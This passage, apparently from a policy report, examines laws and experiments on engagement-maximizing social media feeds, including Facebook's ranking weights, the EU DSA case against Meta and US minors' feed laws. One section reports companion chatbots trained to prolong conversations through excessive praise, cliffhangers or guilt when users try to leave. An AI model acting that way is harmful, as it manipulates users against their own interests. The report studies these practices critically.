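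These limits restrict users rather than the ranking system. They mostly address the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law, because a person who can post 5,000 comments a day can greatly distort a proxy that counts comments.

The rest of the bill dealt with settings. By default, only friends and friends of friends could find or contact a user, and platforms could not prompt users to loosen this. Users could opt in to stronger protections, which devices with parental controls would turn on automatically. Under these protections, a platform could not optimize for time spent, use endless feeds or autoplay, send non-urgent notifications, or show counts of likes and other reactions.

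### Objections, and what Minnesota enacted

TechNet (2024), a technology industry group, told the sponsor, Zack Stephenson, that the bill's unclear definitions made compliance impossible. Robert Singleton of the trade group Chamber of Progress warned at a committee hearing, covered by the Minnesota House of Representatives, that platforms would fear lawsuits and hide anything that might contradict a user's preference, leaving feeds bland. The bill originally let users sue, but the March version let only the attorney general enforce it, which makes that outcome less likely.

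*Preventing Unwanted Experiences*, a slide deck supporting the bill, answers that platforms already have projects that would comply if rolled out more widely, and that the bill deliberately lets users define "quality". This is a good answer for rating buttons but less convincing for the ban, since a platform would still have to decide which posts are "related" to a preference.

CCIA, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had a different complaint about the daily limits, which it said could keep Minnesotans from critical information such as safety alerts. According to the slides, users may read as much public content as they want, and the text of the bill supports this. But the limits do cover the spreading of posts, so CCIA's concern for people who make a living from their posts is more serious. *Minnesota Bills Miss the Mark and Could Leave Users in Dark*, an article on CCIA's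 policy blog, the Disruptive Competition Project, adds that the default settings would stop people from approaching new employers on LinkedIn, which is one of the site's main uses.

Opponents also argued that ranking is editorial discretion protected by the First Amendment. Stephenson replied that his bill differed from laws that courts had struck down in other states. The ban never became law, so no court had to rule on it. HF 4400 stopped at its second reading, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Research*, and its remaining provisions moved to another bill, SF 4097. The act took effect on 1 July 2025.

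| HF 4400 | Law as enacted |
|---|---|
| Ban on promoting unrelated content to maximize engagement | Nothing |
| Duty to rank by quality and expressed preferences | Platforms explain how they assess both, and how they weight them against other signals |
| Daily account limits | Platforms publish whatever limits they have, with statistics on account activity |
| Private default settings | Nothing |
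| Stronger protections on request | Statistics on time spent and notifications |
| Disclosure of experiments on 1,000 or more users | Much the same duty |

The definition of expressed preferences survived, but it now only determines what platforms must explain. Iyer wrote in The Boston Globe's *The surgeon general has new social media guidelines* (2024) that industry opposition had removed some provisions, including one that made it harder for strangers to contact minors. He still valued the disclosures because he had learned from Facebook's internal research how much companies know. The disclosures could also help with a later attempt at daily limits, because the Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025) include the 99th and 99.9th percentiles of each kind of account activity, which a legislator would need to set a limit that the busiest accounts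 can't change.

### A model bill for other states

The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre at Georgetown University, has drafted the *Better Feeds Model Bill*, which any state can adopt. The bill requires a recommender system that uses personal data to "maximize one or more long-term user value metrics" by default. It defines long-term user value as outcomes that fit people's considered, forward-looking preferences or aspirations. Platforms must learn these from settings, searches, survey answers and explicit ratings, or from predictions based on surveys. Feeds for minors must use metrics suited to minors.

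The bill counts clicks, comments, viewing time and likes as engagement, which settles the question about likes that HF 4400 left open. Other signals are harder to classify, such as tapping "not interested", which explicitly states a preference but also indicates disapproval, and the bill counts disapproval as engagement. The bill also does not clearly forbid platforms from using clicks to predict how people would answer a survey.

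A second text, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Modular Legislative Components for Better Algorithmic Feeds*, is milder for adults, because platforms would only have to offer them one feed of this kind as an option. Minors would still get it by default, or a non-personalized feed if the platform doesn't know enough about their preferences.

Like HF 4400, the model bill changes what the system maximizes but doesn't limit how strongly it optimizes. The bill also lets the platform choose its own value metrics, so a company could ask users right after each video whether they want more like it, and the answers might reflect the same momentary appetite as clicks. A regulator could object that such answers aren't forward-looking, but would then be arguing about survey design. The bill does require tests of the results that keep a holdout group on the old version of the feed for at least a year.

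The model bill would also require platforms to disclose their ranking weights, sorted into four groups by relative importance. If a formula had eight signals and replies had the largest weight, the public would learn that replies and one other signal were in the top group. If the platform then multiplied the reply weight by 15, as X did for posts from friends, the disclosure would stay the same. It is also unclear how to rank a very rare signal with a huge negative weight, such as a report on X. The bill leaves such details to a state's attorney general or another agency.

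A further clause, which may be more revealing, would require platforms to publish each year the goals and metrics by which they judge the teams that design their recommender systems. The institute reasons that a platform may track thousands of metrics but judges its staff on the few it cares about most. The institute thinks the public should be alarmed if those few all measure engagement.

Users could sue for $5,000 each, so with a million users in one state, a single violation could in principle cost $5 billion.

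No state had adopted the model by the spring of 2026. The Alabama Legislature's *HB171* (2026) kept the requirements to disclose weights and team metrics and to respect users' stated preferences, but left out the default feed and added age checks for "addictive feeds". The bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Better Social Media Feeds Act* (2026) copied nearly everything except the $5,000 claims. It went to a Senate subcommittee on AI and social media in February. PolicyRisk's *Illinois SB3454* (2026) lists a new co-sponsor and a deadline extended to 15 May as the latest steps, with no vote. The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026) followed the model almost word for word but had not moved beyond its introduction by April.

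Illinois and Minnesota passed simpler bills instead. Illinois lawmakers approved a measure that adjusts algorithmic feeds and other features according to a child's age (NPR Illinois, *Illinois bill limits how social media companies can target feeds to children*, 2026). Minnesota's new act bans feeds based on personal information for children under 16.

The Knight-Georgetown Institute argues in *KGI Applauds Introduction of State Legislative Provisions* (2026) that this kind of law rests on a false choice between engagement feeds and chronological or non-personalized ones, because a platform can also personalize for long-term value. The argument is logically right, but such personalization only helps if the platform can predict what people will value. A legislature that doubts the platform can do this, or will try, has a reason to prefer a cruder rule that it can check. The institute partly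 accepts this reasoning in its fallback for minors.

### Facebook's weights

Facebook had already tried to rank by something more valuable than attention. In January 2018 the company announced in *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018) that its News Feed would favour posts that "spark conversations and meaningful interactions". Mark Zuckerberg expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to value that time more. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), which draws on internal documents, reports that the company also had a less public reason: comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

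Facebook measured "meaningful social interactions" with points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. CNN Business reports that "significant" meant at least five different words or similar units, or in some cases a photo or video. To account for closeness, Facebook then multiplied the points by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment from a stranger, even a hostile one, therefore earned 9 points, the same as nine likes between friends if those counted in full.

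Time on Facebook fell, and the decline in comments slowed. One internal memo found that users got more meaning from posts by people close to them. But in repeated surveys that summer, many users said their feeds had become worse. Publishers and political parties had learned which posts earned points. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from 50% negative to 80% negative because of the change. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades, long before the platform existed. That is a fair answer to the charge that Facebook caused the divisions, but it doesn't explain why the party changed its posts.

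The company spent the next three years lowering some of the weights. Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, trace these changes through internal documents:

| Signal | Earlier weight (a like = 1) | Later weight |
|---|---|---|
| Emoji reactions | 5 in 2017 | 4 in 2018, then 1.5 in 2020 |
| "Angry" reaction | The same as the others | 0 from September 2020 |
| "Love" and "sad" reactions | The same as the others | 2 from September 2020 |
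| Comment of a single character | 15 | 0 |
| Live video | Up to 600 | At most 60 after the Capitol riot of January 2021 |

When Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were just as active as before. Activity may have held steady because the reaction was rare. People clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times, so even at five points each, the angry clicks would have added only about 3% as many points as the likes. But the angry clicks were concentrated on toxic posts and misinformation, so the weight mattered for those posts. These are the company's own findings, and the article doesn't describe the test behind them.

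Other cuts did reduce engagement, and Facebook was slower to make them. A feature called "downstream MSI" boosted posts that the system expected people to comment on or share further along a chain of reshares. In spring 2020, Facebook reduced this boost for civic and health posts, which lowered the spread of false content. When staff proposed extending the change to other topics, Zuckerberg was open to a test, but a memo from the team's leader recorded his condition: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". A company with this policy will lower a weight only until the proxy starts to fall, so a legal limit would make a difference only if it required a larger cut.

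Facebook also found in 2019 that its ranking scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few reached a billion. The company's standard penalty for a suspected bad post was to halve its score, but a post that scored a billion would still be at the top of the feed after the penalty. A cap on scores would have helped with these posts.

### How large an engagement weight can be

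Facebook chose its weights by trial and error. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (Mariano and Frasca, 2026) instead derives a limit from a mathematical model in which recommendations change users' opinions. The model rewards the platform when the recommended stance agrees with the user's opinion, using agreement as a proxy for engagement. It penalizes the platform for polarized opinions, for moving opinions away from where they would otherwise settle, for recommending too strongly, and for recommending a stance far from the user's current view.

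The simplest case has one user and one topic. Let x be the user's opinion, with 0 as neutral, and let u be the recommended stance. Suppose that the user would be neutral without recommendations, that every penalty has a weight of 1 and that engagement has a weight of e. The platform then minimizes

cost = x² + x² + u² + (u − x)² − e × x × u = 3x² + 2u² − (e + 2) × x × u

This cost is positive for every combination except x = u = 0 if (e + 2)² is less than 4 × 3 × 2 = 24, so e must stay below about 2.90. With p for the polarization penalty, d for the penalty on moving opinions, r for the one on strong recommendations and c for the one on mismatch, the limit is

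e < 2 × √((p + d + c) × (r + c)) − 2c

Above the limit, the platform can gain by making both the opinion and the recommendation more extreme. Suppose the user's attachment to their inner belief has a strength of 0.5 in the model. The platform must then recommend 1.5x to hold their opinion at x. With e = 2, the platform's loss is 1.5x², so a neutral opinion is best for it. With e = 4, the loss is −1.5x². An opinion of 20 then scores four times as well as an opinion of 10, and a more extreme opinion always scores better.

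Staying below the limit guarantees good behaviour in the model, but exceeding it doesn't always cause a failure. Mariano and Frasca construct examples of several kinds of failure. In one, opinions grow without bound even when the platform follows its best policy. In another, policies can bring the quantity the platform minimizes arbitrarily close to a lower bound, but none can reach it.

The model isn't based on data. It assumes that the platform knows everyone's opinions and social ties, and it lets opinions grow without limit, which real opinions don't do. But it is useful for deciding how to write a cap on the engagement weight. Raising the polarization penalty from 1 to 4 lifts the limit on the engagement weight from 2.90 to 4.93, and multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change the platform's behaviour. A law that capped the engagement weight at a fixed number would therefore achieve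 nothing unless it also fixed the scale of the other weights, so the cap would have to be a ratio between weights.

### Chatbots that try to keep people talking

Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, have no feed to rank, but developers can still train or instruct them to prolong conversations. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, regulates these chatbots. An earlier version would have required operators to take reasonable steps to prevent the chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or from encouraging people to use them more. Legislators removed that clause before passing the bill.

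Washington State's HB 2225 (2026) requires operators to take reasonable measures against a list of techniques when the user is a minor. The list includes excessive praise meant to prolong use and displays of loneliness or guilt when the user wants to leave. Compliance is easier to check than with HF 4400's ban, because an investigator can look for these behaviours in transcripts without having to prove what the system was maximizing. But the list doesn't stop a developer from training a chatbot to maximize session length, and that chatbot could avoid every listed technique while still ending each evening's conversation on a cliffhanger.

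## Laws that require a feed without personalization

A ban on maximizing engagement is hard to enforce because an investigator has to prove what a feed was maximizing. Lawmakers in the EU, China and several American states have instead regulated the personal data that a feed may use. Their laws all call for a non-personalized feed. Users in the EU and China have to switch personalization off themselves, while in California and New York it is off for minors unless a parent agrees.

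### The right to switch personalization off

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its Article 38 requires very large platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) to offer at least one option without profiling for each of their recommender systems. A platform that ranks a home feed, short videos and comments therefore needs three such options. Article 27, which also covers smaller platforms, requires platforms to explain the main factors in their ranking. If they offer more than one way of ordering posts, they must let users switch at any time, using a control that is "directly and easily accessible" in the part of the service where the ranking happens.

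China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Article 17 requires companies to give users either an option that does not target their personal characteristics or a convenient way to turn recommendations off. Companies must stop the recommendations immediately when a user turns them off. Users can also delete individual labels that a company uses to rank content for them, such as "football fan", and keep the rest.

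Both laws let a company keep profiling anyone who does not use the switch. Their effect therefore depends on how many people find the switch and whether their choice lasts. A Dutch court considered both questions in 2025.

### Bits of Freedom v. Meta

Facebook and Instagram have had chronological feeds since March 2022. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organization, argued that Meta made them hard to find and impossible to keep selected. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users’ right* (Golunova, 2025) recounts that the organization and other European groups first complained to Ireland's platform regulator in April 2025. After talks with Meta failed, Bits of Freedom asked the Amsterdam District Court to rule before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October. The organization estimated that 9.9 million people in the Netherlands used Facebook and 8.2 million used Instagram.

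Bits of Freedom's *Uittreksel voor het Centraal Register voor Collectieve Acties* (2025), a public extract from the summons, describes how users who did find the chronological feed lost it whenever they closed the app and had to return to the profiled feed to read direct messages. If they put the comments under one post in chronological order, the comments under the next post still appeared in the order Meta had chosen. Bits of Freedom (2025) attributes the design to Meta's interest in keeping people in the feed where it can show the most ads based on their interests and behaviour.

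The court ruled on 2 October 2025. CADE Project's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* gives its findings screen by screen:

| Screen | Where the option was | Easy enough to reach? |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram home, iPhone and web | Under "For You" | Yes |
| Instagram home, Android | Behind the Instagram logo | No |
| Instagram Reels (short videos) | Behind a label, or visible only after swiping | No |
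| Facebook home | On another page, reached through a menu | No |
| Facebook Reels | Nowhere | No |
| Comments on both services | Above the comments | Yes |

Meta could not count a search page as the missing option for Facebook Reels, because searching is no substitute for a feed.

The court also found that resetting the choice broke Article 25 of the DSA, which bans designs that manipulate users or seriously impair their ability to choose freely, known as dark patterns. The judge reasoned that people who select the chronological feed probably mean to, because they have to act to get it, whereas people who merely open another part of the app have not decided to give it up. Fabbri's *Ineffective by design* quotes the conclusion that making users choose again and again "leads to choice fatigue and an infringement of users’ autonomy".

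The judge gave Meta two weeks to preserve Dutch users' choice of a feed without personalization, both while they used the app and after they reopened it, and to make the option easy to reach on the screens where it had not been. Meta would owe €100,000 for each day of delay, up to €5 million. The judge refused to order "Profiled" labels or extra disclosures about the ranking.

Meta had told the judge that the changes would take at least six to twelve months. Bits of Freedom considered two weeks enough because X, Bluesky, LinkedIn and Strava already remembered such settings. Meta then asked the appeal court for time until 31 January 2026, citing testing, privacy and security rules, and approval by Apple and Google. On 28 October, the day before the election, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2025) suspended the order until the end of the year. The court accepted that a temporary fix would save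 little time and carry much greater risks.

Meta says the changes went live on 6 January 2026. That was 96 days after the ruling, about half the shortest time Meta had first given, but ten weeks after the election. Most Dutch users can now choose a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow, according to *Court again rules in favour of Bits of Freedom* (2026), an article Bits of Freedom wrote for EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. About 4% of users had to wait until at least mid-March because Meta was still fixing bugs.

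On 10 March, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal (2026) held that the case was still urgent after the election and left the orders in place. It rejected a complaint that the small "v" beside "For You" on iPhones was too obscure, reasoning that people commonly recognize this symbol as a dropdown menu. It also raised the maximum penalty to €10 million.

The court did not decide whether Meta had broken the DSA. Meta withdrew its objections on that point one working day before the hearing and said it would pursue them in full proceedings. The court also left open whether Meta may remove functions such as direct messages from the chronological version, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to that complaint. Removing such functions would make a persistent chronological setting less attractive.

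Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will check whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. Fabbri notes that if Meta wins, Dutch users might go back to the version that people elsewhere in the EU still have. The European Commission, the main enforcer of the DSA against very large platforms, has not officially said what Article 27 requires of the switch, but in July 2026 it made preliminary findings against Meta over addictive design, including highly personalized recommendations.

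The penalties were small for a company of Meta's size. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the original maximum in 50 days, after which delay would have cost nothing more under the order. The court recognized this problem but rejected Bits of Freedom's request for a maximum of €100 million. The new maximum is about €1 per Dutch Facebook user. If the old design earned Meta more than that per user, paying the full penalty would have cost less than complying, until another court or regulator intervened.

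### Why defaults and persistence matter

The European Commission lacks good figures on how many people switch to a feed without profiling. In August 2025 it invited bids for research on how users interact with recommender systems, including how often they switch. Fabbri, writing after the Dutch changes, still considers it an open question whether users will use the control.

Even good figures on switching would be hard to interpret, because the same preferences can produce very different results. Suppose that 1,000 people each open an app ten times a day, and that 200 of them would rather have a non-personalized feed. All the numbers here are invented:

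| Design | What people do | Sessions without profiling |
|---|---|---|
| On by default, hidden switch, resets | 100 of the 200 find the switch and use it in one session out of five | 2% |
| On by default, hidden switch, lasts | The same 100 use it once | 10% |
| On by default, obvious switch, lasts | All 200 use it once | 20% |
| Off by default, choice lasts | Half of the other 800 turn profiling on | 60% |

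A company with the design in the first row could report that only 2% of sessions used the option and conclude that people like the personalized feed, even though ten times as many want something else. The last row is misleading in the opposite direction, because 400 people who would prefer personalization don't have it.

The Amsterdam order moves a platform from the first row toward the third. DLA Piper's *The Amsterdam court putting the DSA into practice* (2025), a law firm's commentary, concludes that all online platforms, even those too small for Article 38 to cover, should now expect to keep a user's choice until the user changes it.

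Mild optimization with a quantilizer limits how much more likely any post becomes for every user, whereas an opt-out weakens the feed only for people who switch. The feed may have the strongest hold on people who never look for the switch. If so, an opt-out could lower the feed's average strength across all users while doing little for those most at risk.

### Off for minors unless a parent agrees

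California and New York make a feed without personalization the default for minors. California's SB 976, passed in 2024, forbids platforms to give minors an "addictive feed" without verifiable parental consent. According to the legislature's digest, published by CalMatters, the ban at first covers only users whom a platform actually knows to be minors, so a platform could avoid much of the ban by not finding out which users are minors. From 1 January 2027, a platform must have reasonably determined that a user is not a minor before providing such a feed without parental consent.

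The law also gives parents controls, including one that selects a feed that does not use information collected from the child and one that limits daily time on addictive feeds, with a default of one hour. The California Attorney General says most of the controls must be on by default. The trade group NetChoice has challenged the law in court.

New York also passed its Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act in 2024, but left much of the detail to the state's attorney general. The final rules came out on 28 July 2026 and are due to take effect on 25 January 2027. Inside Privacy's *New York Publishes Final SAFE for Kids Act Rules*, a law firm's summary, gives the main definitions. A feed counts as addictive if it selects or orders users' posts by information persistently associated with the user or their device, or by the user's past interactions with such posts. The definition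 excludes search results, private messages and posts the user expressly requested. A feed of accounts the user follows can therefore stay available without a parent's consent.

The rules apply to platforms whose monthly active users spend at least 20% of their time on addictive feeds over any six-month period. This share is a proxy for how much a platform depends on such feeds, and a company could manipulate it. Suppose people spend 60 minutes a day on an app, 15 of them on its personalized feed. The share is 25%, so the rules apply. If the company adds games that take up another 20 minutes a day, the share falls to 15/80, or about 19%, and the rules no longer apply, even though nobody spends less time on the feed. The share is also averaged across all users, so an app might be exempt because its adult users mostly send messages, even if its teenage users mostly scroll.

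Before providing an addictive feed without a parent's consent, a platform must establish that the user is at least 18. At least one method of checking age must not require a government-issued ID, and each method must be certified annually, with tests of how often it misclassifies people and how easily they can get around it. The checks also burden adults, who must prove their age to get a personalized feed. NetChoice argues that the information collected would be a new target for data breaches and a new tool for tracking people online. The rules restrict how companies handle this information.

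NetChoice sued on 23 November 2026 to block New York's rules before they take effect. According to *NetChoice sues to block New York’s social media feed rules* (2026), NetChoice argues in its complaint that the state is interfering with how platforms arrange speech. The state replies that the law addresses how certain feeds and notifications keep children on platforms.

In September 2026 California removed the parent's choice for younger teenagers. The new law, *AB 1709* (GovBuddy, 2026), forbids platforms to provide addictive feeds or autoplay to anyone under 16. Platforms must either remove these features from those users' accounts or delete the accounts. SB 976 would still cover 16- and 17-year-olds.

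The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argued before the law passed that it was broad enough to amount to a full ban on social media for teenagers. How accurate this proves will depend partly on whether platforms think a compliant version is worth building. Meta, Google and TikTok sued in early November to stop the law from taking effect in January (Lecher, 2026, *California's new teen social media law challenged in court*).

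The five laws compare as follows, as of early December 2026:

| Law | Who gets a non-personalized feed | Who can turn personalization on | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act | Users of very large platforms who choose it | The user; it may be on by default | In force |
| China's 2022 rules | Users who choose it, or who turn recommendations off | The user; it may be on by default | In force |
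| California SB 976 | Minors | A parent | Age checks due on 1 January 2027 |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Minors | A parent | Due on 25 January 2027; NetChoice is suing |
| California AB 1709 | Under-16s who keep an account | Nobody | Due in January 2027; three companies are suing |

California's new penalties could also be much heavier than the Dutch ones. A knowing violation of AB 1709 can cost a platform up to $50,000 for each affected minor, so a violation affecting 200 minors could cost $10 million. But a court has to consider the platform's size, the severity of the violation and any efforts to comply in good faith.

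### What the feed may still maximize

None of the five laws prohibits ranking by overall popularity. AB 1709, for example, restricts feeds that select posts by information the user provides or that is "otherwise associated with the user or the user’s device". The total number of likes on a post isn't information about the person viewing it, so a platform could still put the most-liked post at the top. The DSA also requires an option without profiling, but that option doesn't have to be chronological.

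To see how much optimization this allows, suppose a platform has three equally large groups of users: football fans, political activists and gardeners. It has five posts to choose from, and the proxy is the chance that a user engages with a post:

| Post | Football fans | Activists | Gardeners | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taunt about football | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Taunt about politics | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
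| Taunt about gardening | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Funny video | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| False rumour about a celebrity | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A personalized feed shows each group its own taunt and averages an engagement of 0.9. A popularity feed shows everyone the rumour and averages 0.6. A newest-first feed averages 0.38 if each post is equally likely to be the newest. The popularity feed therefore keeps about two fifths of the engagement that personalization adds over the newest-first feed.

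Popularity ranking can never get more engagement than personalized ranking if both use the same accurate predictions. Let s(u, a) be the predicted engagement of user u with post a. Choosing one post for everybody gives the left side of this inequality, and choosing the best post for each person gives the right:

highest average over users of s(u, a) ≤ average over users of the highest s(u, a)

The two sides are equal only if one post is a top choice for every user. The more people's tastes differ, the more engagement a platform loses when it can't tell users apart.

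But the popularity feed is no closer to the baseline in KL divergence. Both feeds always pick one post out of five for each user, so each diverges from newest-first order by log 5, or about 1.61 nats. The ban on profiling makes the proxy less precise but does not stop the system from choosing the highest-scoring post every time, so the ban gives no guarantee like the quantilizer's.

Replacing personalized ranking with popularity ranking also changes the type of harm. Personalized ranking shows every user a taunt aimed at their own interests. Popularity ranking removes the taunts but shows everyone the rumour, which nobody sees under personalized ranking and only a fifth of users see under newest-first order. A ban on profiling could therefore reduce material that exploits an individual's weaknesses but spread falsehoods that appeal to almost everyone. Lawmakers worried about both would need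 an additional rule, such as a limit on how widely any one post may spread.

AB 1709 allows a platform to show posts by authors whom the user has expressly requested, provided that it doesn't select or order them by other information about the user and that videos don't play automatically. Such a feed provides some protection against rumours, because a rumour appears only if an author the user follows shares it. The platform could still put the most popular posts by those authors first.

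These laws also remove some useful personalization. Hales and Hawkins (2026), in *Personalization and Youth Online*, point out that the same method can serve different purposes. An education platform may record which lessons a child has finished to offer the right exercise next, while a social media platform may record every scroll and pause to maximize time spent. It is hard to write a rule about data that separates the two, so the American laws rely on exceptions. AB 1709, for example, allows platforms to use privacy and accessibility settings and signals that a user is a minor.

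The exceptions don't cover the long-term value feeds in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's model bill. A feed that uses a teenager's past behaviour to predict what they will be glad to have seen is still personalized, so it would need a parent's consent in New York and would probably be illegal for under-16s in California. The DSA is less restrictive, because it lets a platform offer such a feed if it also provides one without profiling.

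A rule about which data a feed may use is easier to check. A regulator can create two test accounts that follow the same people, use one to watch football videos and the other to watch political ones, and compare their feeds at the same moment. If the two feeds order posts differently every time the test is repeated, the platform is probably using past behaviour. The regulator doesn't need to see the ranking formula or prove what the platform intended.

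AB 1709 may bring back the question of intent, because it describes addictive features as "intended to maximize engagement". If courts treat those words as a condition, a platform could argue that its personalized feed has some other purpose, and prosecutors would have to prove that the feed was intended to maximize engagement.

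## What experiments find when personalized ranking is switched off

Laws that require a non-personalized feed are based on the assumption that at least some people would be better off with one. Researchers have tested this by switching off personalized ranking for randomly chosen users, or by comparing the posts the same person would see with and without it. Companies have run similar tests to learn how much personalization earns them.

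### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

The best-known test ran for three months around the US presidential election of November 2020. Andrew Guess of Princeton and other academics designed it with researchers at Meta. The University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, the project's own summary, says that Meta could reject a design only on legal, privacy or logistical grounds and could not censor findings. Prithvi Iyer's *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (2023) reports that Michael Wagner, an outside academic who observed the collaboration, thought the studies were rigorous but said that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

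In August 2020, Meta recruited American adults through survey invitations at the top of their feeds. The researchers gave a random group of participants a feed with the newest posts first, while a control group kept the usual ranking. On Facebook, people with the ranked feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average US user, and people with the chronological feed spent 37% more. The chronological feed therefore cut time on Facebook by about 21% (1.37/1.73 ≈ 0.79), not by 73%, as some summaries say. On Instagram, it cut time by about 11%.

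Participants with chronological feeds spent some of that time on competing platforms. According to Prithvi Iyer, they spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube, or about 2.2 and 5.6 extra hours over the whole study.

The feeds also had different contents. The last column of this table estimates the change in how much of each kind of post people saw on Facebook, assuming that they saw posts at the same rate per minute but for 21% less time:

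| Kind of post | Average share of Facebook feeds | Change in share with newest-first order | Estimated change in amount seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | +15% | −9% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | +69% | +34% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | −43% | −55% |

On Instagram, the share of political posts rose by 5% and the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 22%. The share of uncivil posts did not fall.

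The chronological feed showed more untrustworthy posts, probably because Facebook penalized suspect posts by lowering their ranking scores, which a chronological feed doesn't use.

The 69% figure may be too high because the control group did not have a normal Facebook feed. From early November, Meta applied 63 emergency measures to reduce the flow of falsehoods. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a University of Technology Sydney commentary, reports a re-analysis estimating that these measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by around 24%. If the cut had applied throughout the study and had not affected the chronological feeds, the increase over a normal feed would have been 28% (1.69 × 0.76 ≈ 1.28). The measures were in force for only part of the study, so the true increase is probably between 28% and 69%.

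The researchers found that switching to a chronological feed had no significant effect on polarization over issues, affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters), political knowledge, or whether people voted. Jennifer Pan, one of the lead researchers, concluded that a chronological feed is "no silver bullet" for polarization.

Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* gives two reasons not to conclude from this that ranking is harmless. First, survey measures of stable attitudes rarely shift in response to short-term product changes, so the researchers would probably have found no effect even if the feed mattered. Second, chronological feeds differ in which posts are eligible, and one limited to friends' original posts would likely perform very differently from one that also includes groups, pages and reshares.

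### Twitter and X

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and colleagues studied 806 Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user, and compared these with the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. Users judged all the tweets in random order. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports the differences between the two sets in standard deviations. A difference of 0.2 moves a typical tweet from the middle of the chronological timeline's range to about the 58th percentile, and 0.75 moves it to about the 77th.

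| Ranked tweets compared with the newest tweets | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side afterwards | −0.17 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Whether the reader wants to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

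The finding on hostility agrees with the fall in uncivil posts on Facebook. The effect on feelings seems to contradict the Facebook study, but Milli's team asked people how they felt right after each tweet, while the Facebook study measured general attitudes weeks or months later, when such feelings may have faded.

The Twitter study covered one moment, and nobody had to live with a different feed. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested that on X in the summer of 2023, without the company's cooperation. They paid 4,965 active American users to keep either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. About three quarters of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one. The experiment could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm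 on separately from the effect of switching it off. These are the results, again in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | No significant effect |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | No significant effect |
| All questions on policy and current news, more conservative | +0.12 | No significant effect |
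| Partisanship and affective polarization | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Wellbeing | No significant effect | No significant effect |

An effect of 0.12 standard deviations is small, enough to move a typical person from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. A small sample can't explain why switching off personalized ranking had no effect, because that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants as the other.

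The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people follow. Users who switched it on began to follow more conservative activists. Gauthier and colleagues found 60% more posts by conservative accounts in these users' chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. People who later switch the algorithm off still follow the accounts it led them to. Another possible explanation is that people who had chosen the chronological feed were different to begin with. The results held up after adjustments for age, education and other recorded traits, but unrecorded traits such as a desire for control could still matter.

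A quantilizer's guarantee is only as good as its baseline, and in the experiment on X, seven weeks of optimization changed the baseline itself. A chronological feed will therefore protect a new user better than someone who has spent years on a ranked one. If the same holds for teenagers, a default that applies from the day they open an account should protect them more than an opt-out they find at 17. Nobody has tested that, though, and the experiment measured adults' politics rather than the harms that worry most legislators.

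Changing the ranking may do more than removing it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 campaign. The researchers used a language model to find posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up or down within the usual feed. This changed how people felt about the other party, unlike the Facebook test and the longer test on X. Milli and colleagues point out that moving such posts down did not reduce how much people liked and shared. But the method requires someone to decide which posts count as hostile, and a ban on personalization has the advantage of avoiding that decision.

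Results may also depend on when a trial takes place. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated a chronological feed rather than testing one. In the simulation, users engaged less on average, but in about a third of the months they engaged more. A trial lasting only a few weeks could therefore fall in one of those months. Users' engagement also spread more evenly over the accounts they already shared posts from.

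### What companies lose

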